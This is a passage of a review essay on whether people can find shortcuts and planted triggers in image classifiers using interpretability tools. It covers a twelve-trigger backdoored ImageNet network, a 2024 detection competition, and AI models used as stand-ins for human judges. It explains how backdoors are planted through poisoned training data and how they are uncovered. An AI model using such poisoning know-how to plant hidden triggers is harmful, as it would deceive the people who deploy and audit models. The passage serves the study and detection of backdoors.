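SNAFUE brings back some of the dependence on data, because it can only return pictures from its collection. Even when the collection contains the right picture, SNAFUE may not rank it highly. When the researchers added the four pictures they had used as planted patches, SNAFUE ranked the right one in its top ten in only two cases.

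### Twelve triggers in one network

A trigger is a planted shortcut that makes a network give one particular wrong answer. Researchers call a network with a trigger "trojaned" or "backdoored". Casper and colleagues planted twelve triggers in a network trained on ImageNet by altering a small share of its training data. The network's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by only 2.9 points, so a normal test would hardly have revealed them.

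There were four triggers of each kind. The success rate is how often a trigger produces the planted answer on images the network did not train on.

| Kind of trigger | What sets it off | Example | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the image | A clownfish gives "albatross" | 95% |
| Style | The whole image takes on the look of another | Elephant skin gives "ice cream" | 94% |
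| Natural object | An object that happens to be in the photograph | A fork gives "cicada" | 37% |

The researchers consider natural objects the most realistic kind of trigger. A network that has learned to associate forks with cicadas resembles an ordinary ImageNet network that associates forks with food.

### Would heat maps work if the trigger were in the picture?

Before testing synthesis, Casper and colleagues pasted the patch triggers into 100 images and ran 16 heat-map methods on them, using two networks with the same triggers. This gave the heat maps an advantage, because the engineer doesn't have images that contain the triggers. A computer measured how well each map correlated, pixel by pixel, with the true position of the patch.

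They compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without using the network. Only Occlusion, which also helped people in the later husky test, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including LIME and the plain gradient map, did modestly better than the edge detector on average.

The scoring may be a little unfair to some maps. The ideal map marks the whole patch evenly, but a network might recognise the clownfish by its stripes alone. A map that correctly marked only the stripes would then lose points. Occlusion covers the picture in blocks, so its maps are more likely to fill the patch. Still, the engineer has little reason to use a map that does no better than an edge detector instead of looking at the picture.

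### How often did people pick the right trigger?

The human test used 1,000 participants in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw results from one synthesis method, and the tenth saw results from all nine. For each trigger, participants looked at the method's ten best pictures and chose which of eight options the pictures resembled. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

These are the shares of correct answers. The averages for each kind of trigger are calculated from Casper and colleagues' results for individual triggers.

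| What participants saw | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust feature-level adversaries | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| The same, with a retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Output neuron (CPPN) | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patches | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Inner neurons (CPPN) | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
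| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Output neuron (Fourier) | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Inner neurons (Fourier) | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| All nine methods | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

No single method reached 50% overall, but results differed greatly between kinds of trigger. With the best methods, most people recognised the natural objects. No group did well on the styles, and even the group that saw all the pictures did worse than chance on them.

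The three methods that did best on natural objects all use an image generator, directly or as a first step. A generator trained on photographs is good at drawing things like forks and sandwiches, which probably helped. The engineer would need a generator that can draw radiographs with tags on them.

Pictures of inner neurons were less useful than pictures of the output neuron, at least with the drawing network (24% against 37%). Both were useless with the Fourier version. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network usually recognises a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, so no single neuron represents it. Many of the inner neurons also respond to features that have little to do with the trigger, which distract the viewer.

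The group that saw the pictures from every method did best, but its lead over the best single method was not statistically significant. The right clues were usually there. For each of the eight patches and natural objects, at least 69% of the people shown the best method's pictures chose the right answer. Those best results average 89%, which is somewhat inflated because the best methods were picked afterwards, while the group with all the pictures averaged 70%. That group saw good pictures mixed with misleading ones and had no way to tell which to trust.

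It is also hard to predict which method will work. For the fork, 98% of people were right with the original robust feature-level adversaries, but only 1% were right with the retrained generator, a closely related method. For the doughnut, the retrained generator did better, with 86% right against 61%.

### What does choosing from eight options measure?

The 1% for the fork is far below chance, so the pictures must have looked to participants more like one of the wrong options. An engineer with the same pictures would have searched for a fault that didn't exist.

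With TABOR, however, 45% of participants chose the right answer for a style trigger based on jellybeans, over three times the chance rate. Casper and colleagues say that TABOR's pictures essentially looked like random noise, and suspect that the noise happened to resemble the correct option more than the others. When people have to choose, useless pictures can still push most of them towards the same option, whether or not it is correct.

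This makes 12.5% an unreliable baseline, because it assumes that people with no information spread their answers evenly over the options. The study had no control group that saw pictures from a network without triggers, which would have shown how people actually choose. The high scores are still convincing, since noise is very unlikely to lead 98% of people to choose "fork". For scores like 25% or 30% on a single trigger, it's hard to tell whether the pictures helped.

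Recognising a trigger is also much easier than naming one. Someone who sees a blurry metallic shape may be able to choose "fork" from a list, but without the list they might say "jewellery" or nothing. The researchers made the choice moderately difficult by picking wrong options that resembled the right one in colour or meaning. The options were words for natural objects and images for patches and styles, so the scores for the three kinds of trigger aren't strictly comparable.

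The participants also saw pictures only for classes with a trigger, and every question had a right answer, so they didn't have to find out whether anything was wrong. The engineer would have to generate pictures for every class and decide which ones show something that doesn't belong. Synthesis produces pictures for a network without a trigger too, and the study doesn't measure how often people would see a trigger in those.

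### The 2024 competition

Casper and his colleagues then invited others to improve on these results in a competition at the 2024 Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the main prize was $4,000 for beating the 49% scored by the group that had seen all nine methods. Entrants submitted ten pictures or captions for each of the twelve triggers, and the organisers tested these on 100 people, who chose from the same eight options.

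Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, describe four entries, listed here in order of their results:

1. **RFLA-Gen2**, by Jieun Yun's team, improved on the retrained generator. It penalises patches that look like the target class, so that the generator doesn't simply draw a cicada to get the answer "cicada". It also compares the network's predictions with those of a network without triggers.
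2. **FEUD**, by Hayden Moore's team, generates a rough patch, has CLIP describe it in words, and gives both to an image generator to produce a cleaner picture.
3. **TextCAVs**, by Angus Nicolson, produces words instead of pictures. It is a version of TCAV that needs only the name of a concept, and it lists the words that affect this network's output much more than that of an ordinary ImageNet network.
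4. **Prototype Generation**, by Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow, optimises the pixels with few restrictions, to avoid pictures that look sensible but misrepresent the network. It rewards variety, in the hope that one of the pictures will show the trigger. The ordinary features of the class still tended to crowd it out.

Yun's team set a new record with a single method that beat the nine earlier ones combined. No entry beat another on every trigger. Across the 2023 study and the competition, several methods have helped people find the patches and natural objects, but the styles are still hard to find.

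The accuracy of FEUD's captions varies by trigger. In Carnegie Mellon University's *SaTML CNN Interpretability Competition Submission* (2024), the caption for the sandwich trigger describes a hamburger with lettuce and tomato, which is close enough to a sandwich. The caption for the apple trigger reads "someone holding a blue and green object in their hands". A person given eight options might still choose "apple" from that caption, but the engineer, without those options, probably wouldn't identify it.

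### Naming four secret triggers

The second challenge had no list of options. The network also contained four natural-object triggers that the researchers had kept secret, and entrants could use any means to find them. These were their guesses:

| Entry | Spoon (gives "lawn mower") | Carrot (gives "drum") | Chair (gives "coho salmon") | Potted plant (gives "punching bag") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
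| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket (wrong) | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree (wrong) |
| SNAFUE, used by Hieu Minh Nguyen | Spoon | Barrel (wrong) | White dog (wrong) | Boxing gloves (wrong) |

Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right, and two entries identified all four triggers. This is better evidence that synthesis and related methods can reveal a feature that the data does not contain than the multiple-choice scores are, because the entrants had to name the feature themselves.

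They were specialists, though, and had up to six months. They knew that the network had four more triggers and that all four were natural objects, and they seem to have known which class each one made the network predict. They could also practise on twelve other triggers in the same network, for which the answers were public.

Both entries that found all four triggers compared the network with one that had none. This is easy with ImageNet because anyone can download an ordinary network trained on it. But the engineer may have no second knee network, or only one from the same supplier with the same fault.

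### Are planted triggers easier to find than natural shortcuts?

Casper and colleagues warn that finding triggers may be much easier than finding real faults, because networks tend to learn triggers very strongly. They cite Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, who define a feature's strength by how much one more training example changes the model. Write $g(k)$ for the model's average performance on images with the feature when exactly $k$ training images contain it. The strength is then

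$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

A rare dog breed is a strong feature because one more photograph of it may noticeably improve a model's performance on that breed. Adding a photograph with some sky in it changes almost nothing.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume, rather than show, that a planted trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They reason that a stronger feature would make a better trigger. They also point out that some natural features behave just like triggers. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet model with no planted trigger predict "tennis ball". Some natural shortcuts may therefore be as easy to find as a planted trigger, but a weak tendency like the colour in *Two4Two* probably isn't.

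Strength doesn't explain very well why people found some of this network's triggers more often than others. The styles almost always produced the planted answer, but people couldn't find them. The natural objects produced it little more than a third of the time, and people found them most often. Among the secret triggers, the chair had the lowest success rate (18%) and the potted plant the highest (40%), yet four entries found the chair and only three found the plant. Success rates aren't the same as strength in Khaddaj and colleagues' sense, since a small fork in the corner of a photograph may have little effect even if the network has learned forks well. Still, it seems to matter more whether a method can draw the trigger as something people recognise. A wood-grain look spread over a whole picture lacks the shape and name that a chair has.

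### Work since the competition

Nobody appears to have published new human results on the twelve triggers since 2024, but two related methods now address a problem closer to the one an engineer faces.

Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, applied Nicolson's competition entry to chest X-rays. They train a linear map that converts CLIP's representation of a phrase into a direction $v$ in the activations of the network they want to explain. They work at the last layer before the class scores, where the TCAV sensitivity becomes

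$$S = w \cdot v$$

with $w$ the weights of the class. This is the same for every image, so once the map exists, testing a new concept takes only a phrase. Training the map does need images, but they don't have to show the concept.

The researchers removed from the training data every patient who had a collapsed lung but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, so that every remaining patient with a collapsed lung also had a device. They then ranked 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports by how much each one raised the network's score for a collapsed lung. Of the top 50, 44 mentioned devices and two described the condition. For a network trained on the full data, 13 of the top 50 mentioned devices and 28 described the condition.

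A reader would easily notice 44 sentences about tubes in a list, and the engineer could get such a list for her knee network without owning a tagged radiograph, as long as some report mentioned tags. The 13 sentences for the normal network are harder to interpret, because they could be noise, or that network may also rely somewhat on devices, as real chest X-ray models do. Nicolson and colleagues read the lists themselves, so nobody has tested whether other people would draw the right conclusion.

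*DEXTER*, the method that writes reports about classifiers, is also a form of feature synthesis. It changes the words of a prompt until an image generator produces pictures that strongly activate the chosen class. A language model then describes what the pictures have in common. This takes about ten minutes per class and needs no images from the user.

The crowdworkers rated its reports on gender bias about 4 out of 5, but they had already read in the question whether the classifier had the bias. Like the people with eight options, they didn't have to come up with the answer themselves.

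## Can an AI model stand in for the human participants?

Tests with people are slow and expensive. Sixt and colleagues put the cost of comparing one new method with their sorted grid at about £1,400, and Casper and colleagues needed 1,000 participants for their trigger test. According to *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), only 128 papers from the last decade, or 0.70% of the literature on explainable AI, tested their explanations on people. Many of the others never claimed that people would understand their explanations, but only 56% of the papers that did make this claim tested it with people.

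Some researchers therefore give the explanation to an AI model and score its answers. A good score could mean that the model can find the shortcut, which would help the engineer even if people couldn't find it. But the model can replace participants only if its score predicts how well people would do with the same explanation, including where they would fail. In the *Two4Two* study, people who saw discovered concepts got 32.2% of the answers right. A model that got 95% right from the same pictures would be very good at finding the shortcut, but its score would greatly overestimate how well people do.

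### CLIP and the planted triggers

Casper and colleagues tried this in 2023 with CLIP. CLIP answered the same eight-option questions as the participants. For a synthesised picture with representation $p$ and options with representations $o_1, \dots, o_8$, its confidence in option $i$ is

$$P_i = \frac{e^{c \cos(p,\, o_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{8} e^{c \cos(p,\, o_j)}}$$

where $c$ is a constant. For most methods, the researchers averaged CLIP's confidence in the right option over all ten pictures. CLIP did worse than people and was less consistent, and they concluded that human trials were still the best standard.

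The comparison is a little unfair to CLIP. The human score is the share of people who chose the right option, while CLIP's is its average confidence in that option. If CLIP gave the right option, "fork", 0.30 and each of the other seven 0.10, it would choose correctly every time but score only 30%. People also saw the ten pictures together, so they could look for what the pictures had in common.

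An AI stand-in could score lower than people and still rank the methods in the same order, which is what a researcher choosing between methods needs. Casper and colleagues published both sets of scores side by side but didn't report how well the two rankings agreed.

They also tried a harder task without options. One model captioned each of ten natural pictures that fooled a network, and ChatGPT summarised what the captions had in common. This worked for pictures of cats and of children. For red cars, the summary mentioned the cars but not their colour, and for pictures with parallel stripes, ChatGPT found no common theme. People were clearly better, but these models are now several generations old.

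### GPT-5 and the caption test

More recently, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) tested in *Visual-TCAV* whether a network relies more on the object or on the writing in the picture, the same question Kim and colleagues had put to crowdworkers. Their method extends TCAV by estimating how much a concept contributed to a single prediction and mapping where the network detected it.

GPT-5 was the only judge, and no people took part. The paper first came out in 2024, before GPT-5 existed, so the experiment was added in a later revision.

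De Santis and colleagues trained one network on pictures without tags and another on pictures that all carried a tag, a letter in a coloured square, such as a "T" for taxis. They then put the wrong tags on test pictures and confirmed that the first network relied on the object and the second on the tag. They showed GPT-5 explanations from both networks for 60 pictures of cucumbers and taxis, and asked whether the object or the tag seemed more responsible for the network's prediction. GPT-5 could also answer that it couldn't tell, which counted as wrong.

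| Explanation | Cucumbers correct | Taxis correct | Overall correct | Couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual-TCAV | 96.7% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 0.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 60.0% | 83.3% | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 80.0% | 65.8% | 0.0% |

A judge that always answered "the object" would have scored 50%, so the Integrated Gradients maps for cucumbers were almost useless to GPT-5. Its score with Grad-CAM depends partly on how we count the cases where it couldn't tell. If we leave them out, GPT-5 was right 84% of the time.

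The task was much easier with Visual-TCAV than with the other two methods, which makes the 98.3% less impressive. GPT-5 got one explanation for the object and another for the tag, and each included a number for the concept's contribution, so it mainly had to see which number was larger. With the other two methods, it got a single heat map and had to judge by eye. The result is good evidence that Visual-TCAV's numbers are right for these networks, but comparing two numbers takes little understanding of the network.

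De Santis and colleagues point out that Kim and colleagues had reached the same conclusion about heat maps in tests with human subjects. Both studies found that heat maps can mislead, but that doesn't show that GPT-5 responds to the maps as people do. Kim and colleagues' crowdworkers were right 52% of the time, but their test used different pictures, different networks and partly different kinds of map from GPT-5's. Testing whether GPT-5 predicts people's answers would require showing people the same 360 explanations.

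### Sorting words into relevant and irrelevant

In the studies above, the model had to interpret pictures. A language model can also replace people in removing unwanted concepts from a list, which requires only words.

Enouen and Galhotra gave this job to GPT-3.5 as well as to their six students, for the readable model that lists its concepts as words. The prompt told GPT-3.5 to call a concept spurious if it was not a physical attribute of the object and might go along with the label because of a bias in the data, such as background scenery. On average, GPT-3.5 removed more concepts than the students. The worst-group accuracies were:

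| | *Waterbirds*, students | *Waterbirds*, GPT-3.5 | *MetaShift*, students | *MetaShift*, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 25.8% | 25.8% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| After removal | 13.9% | 2.5% | 73.9% | 79.6% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 33.2% | 38.0% | 84.4% | 83.0% |
| Removal and the full method | 51.9% | 58.3% | 89.3% | 87.5% |

With the full method, GPT-3.5's choices did about as well as the students'. GPT-3.5 was 6.4 points ahead on *Waterbirds*, where the students' results varied by much more than that, and slightly behind on *MetaShift*. This is encouraging for someone who only wants to repair a model, since GPT-3.5 is weak by current standards.

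GPT-3.5 probably chose different concepts from the students. After removal alone, its *Waterbirds* models got only 2.5% of the worst group right, compared with 13.9% for the students' models, so retraining probably hid much of the difference. Enouen and Galhotra don't report how often GPT-3.5 agreed with the students. The students agreed with each other only about half the time on these word lists, so there may be no typical human answer for a stand-in to predict.

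They also used GPT-3.5 on the celebrity photographs with the gender shortcut, but did not compare it with human participants there. The full method raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Pro in a similar way. Its method erases concepts from a network's activations to find two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of concepts that keeps the network's answer the same when all other concepts are erased. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set whose erasure changes the answer.

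The method can produce thousands of such sets, so Gemini sorted the vocabulary into concepts relevant or irrelevant to the class. An explanation counted as fully plausible if all the concepts present in the image were relevant and all those counted as absent were irrelevant. Most explanations leaned towards relevant concepts, but many were mixed. One common explanation for pictures of ships combined "boat" and "sea" with "sausage" and "wreck".

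Nobody had planted a shortcut here, so there was no known correct answer to check against. Gemini judged whether a word fits a class, not whether the network uses it. "Sausage" could be a shortcut or an error in how the method names concepts. The method has to translate the activations of networks other than CLIP into CLIP's, and Canizales and colleagues think poor translation may explain why one type of network looked less plausible than the others. They don't report checking Gemini's sorting against people's.

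### Do models agree with people about the same explanations?

Several 2026 studies did make that kind of check, though none of them used a planted shortcut.

*CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study in subject because it uses concept bottleneck models. People saw a photograph, its true class, and the predictions of two models, with up to five concepts behind each prediction. They chose the more useful explanation or called it a tie. Three people judged each of 900 pairs, and all three agreed on only 31.4% of them. Five small multimodal models then scored every explanation from 1 to 9, and the researchers added up the scores. The totals matched people's clear preferences 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random rankings and 63.3% for the best single model. When people were unanimous, the totals matched their choice 83% of the time.

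This agreement is decent, but it is about which explanation people prefer, and those preferences can work against finding shortcuts. Suppose one model uses the sea to recognise gulls and its explanation correctly lists "sea", while another model's explanation lists "hooked beak". Many people would choose the beak as better support for "gull". A set of judges that predicts this choice well will give a low score to the explanation that exposes the shortcut.

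In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) examined people's actions as well as their preferences. They adapted five published human studies, on tasks such as improving a medical model or deciding whether to watch a recommended film, and ran them on 14 multimodal models. The average rank correlation with the human results was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

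In three of the five studies, people compared only three conditions. Three items can be ranked in six ways, and three of those six correlate at 0.5 or more with any given order. A model that ranked the conditions at random would therefore reach 0.5 half the time.

The medical task, in which 70 healthcare professionals used explanations to correct the training data, was the most like looking for a shortcut. The average correlation on that task was 0.57. Twelve of the 14 models had positive correlations, but Claude 4.8 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet both scored −0.50, with very wide margins of error. GPT-5 mini was the best stand-in across all five studies, ahead of the larger GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better stand-in.

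Kenny and colleagues also work out when a stand-in is sure to get the order right. Let $\mu_i$ be people's average score with explanation $i$, and $\epsilon_i$ the amount by which the model's average differs from it. The model puts explanations $i$ and $j$ in the right order if

$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

A model can rank two methods correctly even if it gets both scores wrong, as long as it is wrong by a similar amount on each. In *Two4Two*, people scored 80.8% with the sorted grid and 84.5% with counterfactuals, a gap of 3.7 points. If a model scored 6 points above people with the grid and 1 point above them with counterfactuals (invented numbers), it would get 86.8% and 85.5%, which reverses the ranking. The grid led concepts by 48.6 points, so the model's two errors would have to differ by much more to reverse that ranking. Stand-ins are therefore most reliable for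 differences so large that a small human study would also detect them.

How well a model agrees with people also depends on what they are judging. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026), a model and human annotators scored 192 concept explanations. Their rankings correlated at 0.92 for conciseness, 0.64 for how well an explanation separates one class from others, and only 0.23 for a measure based on counting concepts. Good agreement on style therefore doesn't imply good agreement on content.

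Plausible explanations can also mislead models too easily. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, varied the explanations that accompanied fixed answers to questions about pictures. Ordinary, plausible explanations misled 14 models about as much, on average, as deliberately persuasive arguments. People make this mistake too, as when participants in the loan study justified the influence of an applicant's college. But a model could stand in for people only if the same explanations misled it about as often.

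### Stand-ins that barely use the explanation

A model may also answer correctly without using the explanation. *ConSim* (2025) introduced a test in which a language model studies explanations of a text classifier and then predicts the classifier's answers on new texts, much as people did in the later husky test. The paper presents this as a cheap way to decide which human studies are worth running, not as a replacement for them.

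Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, repeated and extended the test. They chose texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so always giving the correct label would score 50%. Language models given only the task description and the class names still scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes there without any information about the classifier. Adding explanations changed the scores only slightly. For texts about dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described "dentist" with words about teeth and another with words about professors, but the average scores were the same for both methods.

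*ConSim* tries to prevent this by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1", so that the model has to learn from the explanations what each label stands for. Poché and colleagues found that this is flawed too. When they added a fake method whose only "concept" is the name of the predicted class, it beat all the real concept methods. The fake method gives no information about how the classifier works, but it reveals, for example, that Class_1 means "surgeon".

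The planted-shortcut tests would be especially vulnerable to a model's prior knowledge. Wolves on snow are a textbook example and *Waterbirds* is a standard dataset, so both are probably in a current model's training data, and the model could name the background without using the heat map. Kenny and colleagues had a similar problem with a study about blood alcohol, because the formula is widely known, so they replaced it with invented data and meaningless feature names. A vision test could similarly use a shortcut that nobody has written about, and a control condition without explanations would show how well the model can guess.

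### Letting the model do the search

An AI agent that searches for the shortcut on its own does not have to imitate people. Li and colleagues tested their agent on models they built to cover 18 categories of visual dependence. The agent also found dependencies in CLIP's image encoder and in YOLOv8, a widely used object detector.

But the agent's success rate doesn't show whether the engineer would do better with heat maps or with concepts. To test whether a model can stand in for people in that comparison, researchers could give it the three *Two4Two* displays and compare its answers for each attribute with the published human answers. A good stand-in would find the legs with counterfactuals, often miss colour in the sorted grid, and wrongly suspect the background with concepts.

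## How far do results with planted shortcuts carry over to real ones?

Nobody planted the hospital tag shortcut in the engineer's knee network to test her. Whether the human-subject tests apply to her depends on how closely the participants' task resembles hers and how closely planted shortcuts resemble those models learn from real data.

### What does each question measure?

Researchers have given participants six main kinds of task. Each has its own chance level and can mislead in its own way:

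| What participants do | Score without any information | How the score can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rate listed features as relevant or irrelevant | 50% | The list names the shortcut, so nobody has to think of it |
| Choose the cause from eight options | 12.5% | Useless pictures can push most people towards the same option |
| Name the cause freely | Near 0%, unless the shortcut is easy to guess | Someone has to decide whether a vague answer counts |
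| Predict the model's answers | 50% if the model is wrong on half the images | People can learn a rule without seeing it as a fault |
| Strike out unwanted concepts | No fixed level | Accuracy afterwards also depends on how researchers repair the model |
| Recommend the model or reject it | No fixed level | People may reject a model without finding the flaw, or find the flaw and approve the model anyway |

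An engineer checking a real model has no list of possible shortcuts to choose from, so tests that ask people to name the shortcut in their own words are closest to her task. These tests still need a control group that sees no explanations, because people can name the right shortcut without them, as some students did in the 2016 husky test.

A list of possible features makes the task easier, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. If the *Two4Two* participants had filled in a blank form, some of those who correctly called colour relevant might never have thought of it. Without the list, counterfactuals might help people find colour less than they appeared to, or more if people with plain examples depended more on the list.

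### People approved a model they knew was biased

Recommendations are the hardest of these measures to interpret. Sixt and colleagues refined their study over more than ten pilots and found that people judged a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. They mention this in one sentence, without numbers, so we don't know how common it was. This is consistent with the 2016 husky test, where at least one student named the snow and still trusted the classifier.

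Approving a biased model isn't always unreasonable, since it may still be right most of the time. The problem is that a recommendation combines what people noticed with what they were willing to tolerate. Let $p$ be the share of participants who notice the shortcut, $r$ the share of those who then reject the model, and $q$ the share of the others who reject it for some other reason, such as a messy heat map. The overall rejection rate is

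$$R = p\,r + (1 - p)\,q$$

Suppose 40% of participants reject a model (the numbers here are invented). This could happen if 80% noticed the shortcut, and 45% of them and 20% of the others rejected the model (0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40). It could also happen if only 20% noticed, and all of them and 25% of the others rejected the model (0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40). The rejection rate is the same in both cases, even though the explanation worked well in the first and badly in the second.

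This weakens the main conclusion of the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues. Their unwarned participants gave the spurious model middling ratings, which could mean that they missed the shortcut or that some found it and didn't mind. Comparisons between explanations are less affected. If every group is equally tolerant of the shortcut, a lower rating with one explanation still suggests that more people in that group noticed something.

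Comparing warned with unwarned participants is riskier because warned participants also learn that a shortcut is a reason to reject a model. The warning can therefore raise $r$ without helping anyone notice more shortcuts.

Measuring recommendations is useful to a hospital, because an explanation doesn't protect patients if the engineer finds the tag and approves the network anyway. But that is a problem with her decision, which a clearer explanation might not solve.

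### A shortcut that nobody planted

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* allows a fairly direct comparison, because the researchers neither planted nor strengthened the shortcut in *Follicles*, one of its five datasets. *Follicles* contains 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, which a model must classify as early-stage or growing. The correct criterion is the number of cell layers, but growing follicles also tend to be larger, so a model can use size instead.

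The researchers trained the same type of network on every dataset. For the other four, the table shows the version in which both classes have equally few exceptions, meaning images where the shortcut points to the wrong class:

| Task | Shortcut | Origin | Exceptions | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Background brightness | Planted | 2% | 1.8% |
| Smiling or not | Strength of a watermark | Planted | 2% | 7.3% |
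| Healthy or cancerous tissue | Colour cast from the hospital | Strengthened by selecting images | 2% | 9.2% |
| Blond or not | Gender | Strengthened by selecting images | 2% | 38.2% |
| Early or growing follicle | Size | Natural | 18% | 48.1% |

The follicle network depends on its shortcut much less than most of the other networks do. People see more evidence of a shortcut when a model follows it more often, so this difference suggests that many planted shortcuts are unusually easy to find. However, this is only one natural shortcut, and others may be stronger.

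Tests with planted shortcuts can instead underestimate methods that learn from a model's mistakes. These methods need exceptions to the shortcut. *Follicles* has 272, while each of the other datasets in the table has only 20 in its training and validation images. A method could therefore fail on a nearly perfect planted shortcut and still work on a natural one.

The share of exceptions only partly explains how much a network relies on a shortcut. Gender has as few exceptions as the watermark, but the network relied on it less. The researchers suggest that gender is harder for a network to use because it combines many features of a face.

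### Which differences make a test too easy?

Planted shortcuts also tend to be more visible. The letters "MGH" look out of place on a photograph of a dog, so a participant may notice them without understanding the explanation. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit by DeGrave and colleagues in which dermatologists helped interpret counterfactual images for five skin classifiers. The classifiers used pigmentation, as dermatologists do, but also the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the picture. The last two cues would look normal in any single image. Even tests with known natural shortcuts may overestimate how well people find shortcuts, because they include only those that somebody has already found.

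A test with one planted shortcut may underestimate how often people realise that something is wrong with a model that has several, and overestimate how often they find everything that is wrong with it. Suppose a model has four shortcuts and a person has an independent 50% chance of finding each. The person then has a 94% chance of finding at least one, but only a 6% chance of finding all four. In practice the chances aren't independent, since people may stop looking after their first discovery.

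Whether the shortcut overlaps with the object matters most for methods that highlight regions. A tag in the corner is easy to reveal with these methods, while the shortcuts in *Two4Two*, which overlap with the object, are hard. Real models have both kinds of shortcut. When Wong and colleagues collected crowdworkers' descriptions of the patterns that ImageNet classifiers use, the most common ones concerned an object's colour and shape. Not all of these are shortcuts, but they show that models often use features that can't be distinguished by highlighting a region. Follicle size is another example, because a heat map that marks the whole follicle would look right even if the model relied on its size.

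*Salient ImageNet* (2021) shows how overlap can also affect which features are labelled spurious. Crowdworkers classified features of ImageNet models as part of the main object, a separate object or the background. The researchers counted a feature as spurious if most workers chose a separate object or the background, and 160 features met this rule. Under it, follicle size would count as a proper feature. The researchers warn that their approach may also miss signals such as gender or race, which have no particular location.

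### Who can tell that a feature is improper?

A person who knows nothing about follicles could discover that a network responds to size and see no reason to object. Most planted-shortcut tests don't require such specialist knowledge. Anyone can see that a tag has nothing to do with a dog's breed, and on the *Two4Two* form, participants report only what the network uses. These tests therefore probably overestimate how well people without medical training would do on medical images.

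Tests with planted shortcuts may also underestimate how well specialists would do, because nobody has prior knowledge of invented animals like those in *Two4Two*. A biologist looking at follicles would have relevant knowledge, although that knowledge could also make a familiar-looking explanation seem too convincing.

Even experts may disagree about what counts as a shortcut. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) describes a panel of clinicians, statisticians, social scientists and human factors engineers who interpreted counterfactual images together. In one task, the model predicted whether someone smoked, and the counterfactuals showed wider blood vessels. Smoking widens blood vessels, but wide vessels don't define a smoker, so whether the model should use them depends on its purpose.

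With faces, deciding whether a link is spurious can come down to intuition. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) alters a face until one classifier's output changes, then checks which other classifiers' outputs change too. The output for rosy cheeks often changed, and the researchers called this link probably spurious because they saw no intuitive reason for it. To check their method, they had to build a shortcut by mixing an eyebrow classifier into a smile classifier. The relative change in the eyebrow output rose from 0.01 to 0.97, which confirmed that the method could detect a known link, but not that they were right about rosy cheeks.

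### Does failing an easy test predict failure in practice?

If people can't find one strong, conspicuous shortcut beside the object, they will probably struggle to find several weak ones on the object itself. This argument works fairly well for the hospital tag. If unwarned participants really did miss the tag, the engineer has reason to doubt that people would find subtler shortcuts. She could conclude little about subtler shortcuts if participants had found it.

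The argument is less convincing for *Two4Two*, because its colour shortcut isn't easy. Sixt and colleagues limit their claim to natural images with overlapping features and acknowledge that the results might change with shortcuts that stand out more or less.

Participants had met the animals only minutes earlier, but their unfamiliarity can't explain the main result, because people given plain examples were also new to the animals and did far better. A stronger argument that the test was unfairly hard on concept explanations is that a network trained on eight grey-looking or coloured blocks may not develop the recognisable features that networks learn from photographs. The quality of these features affects discovered concepts more than plain examples. Only a test on natural images could settle this objection.

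### Tools for real medical and face images

Several tools from 2025 and 2026 address natural shortcuts, but their developers mostly tested them without asking anyone else to find one.

Rahman and colleagues built an image generator with a separate control for each of seven features that dermatologists check in moles. Turning up one control shows how a classifier's melanoma score responds to that feature. They tested this audit on other classifiers trained to detect just one of the features, so that they would know the right answer.

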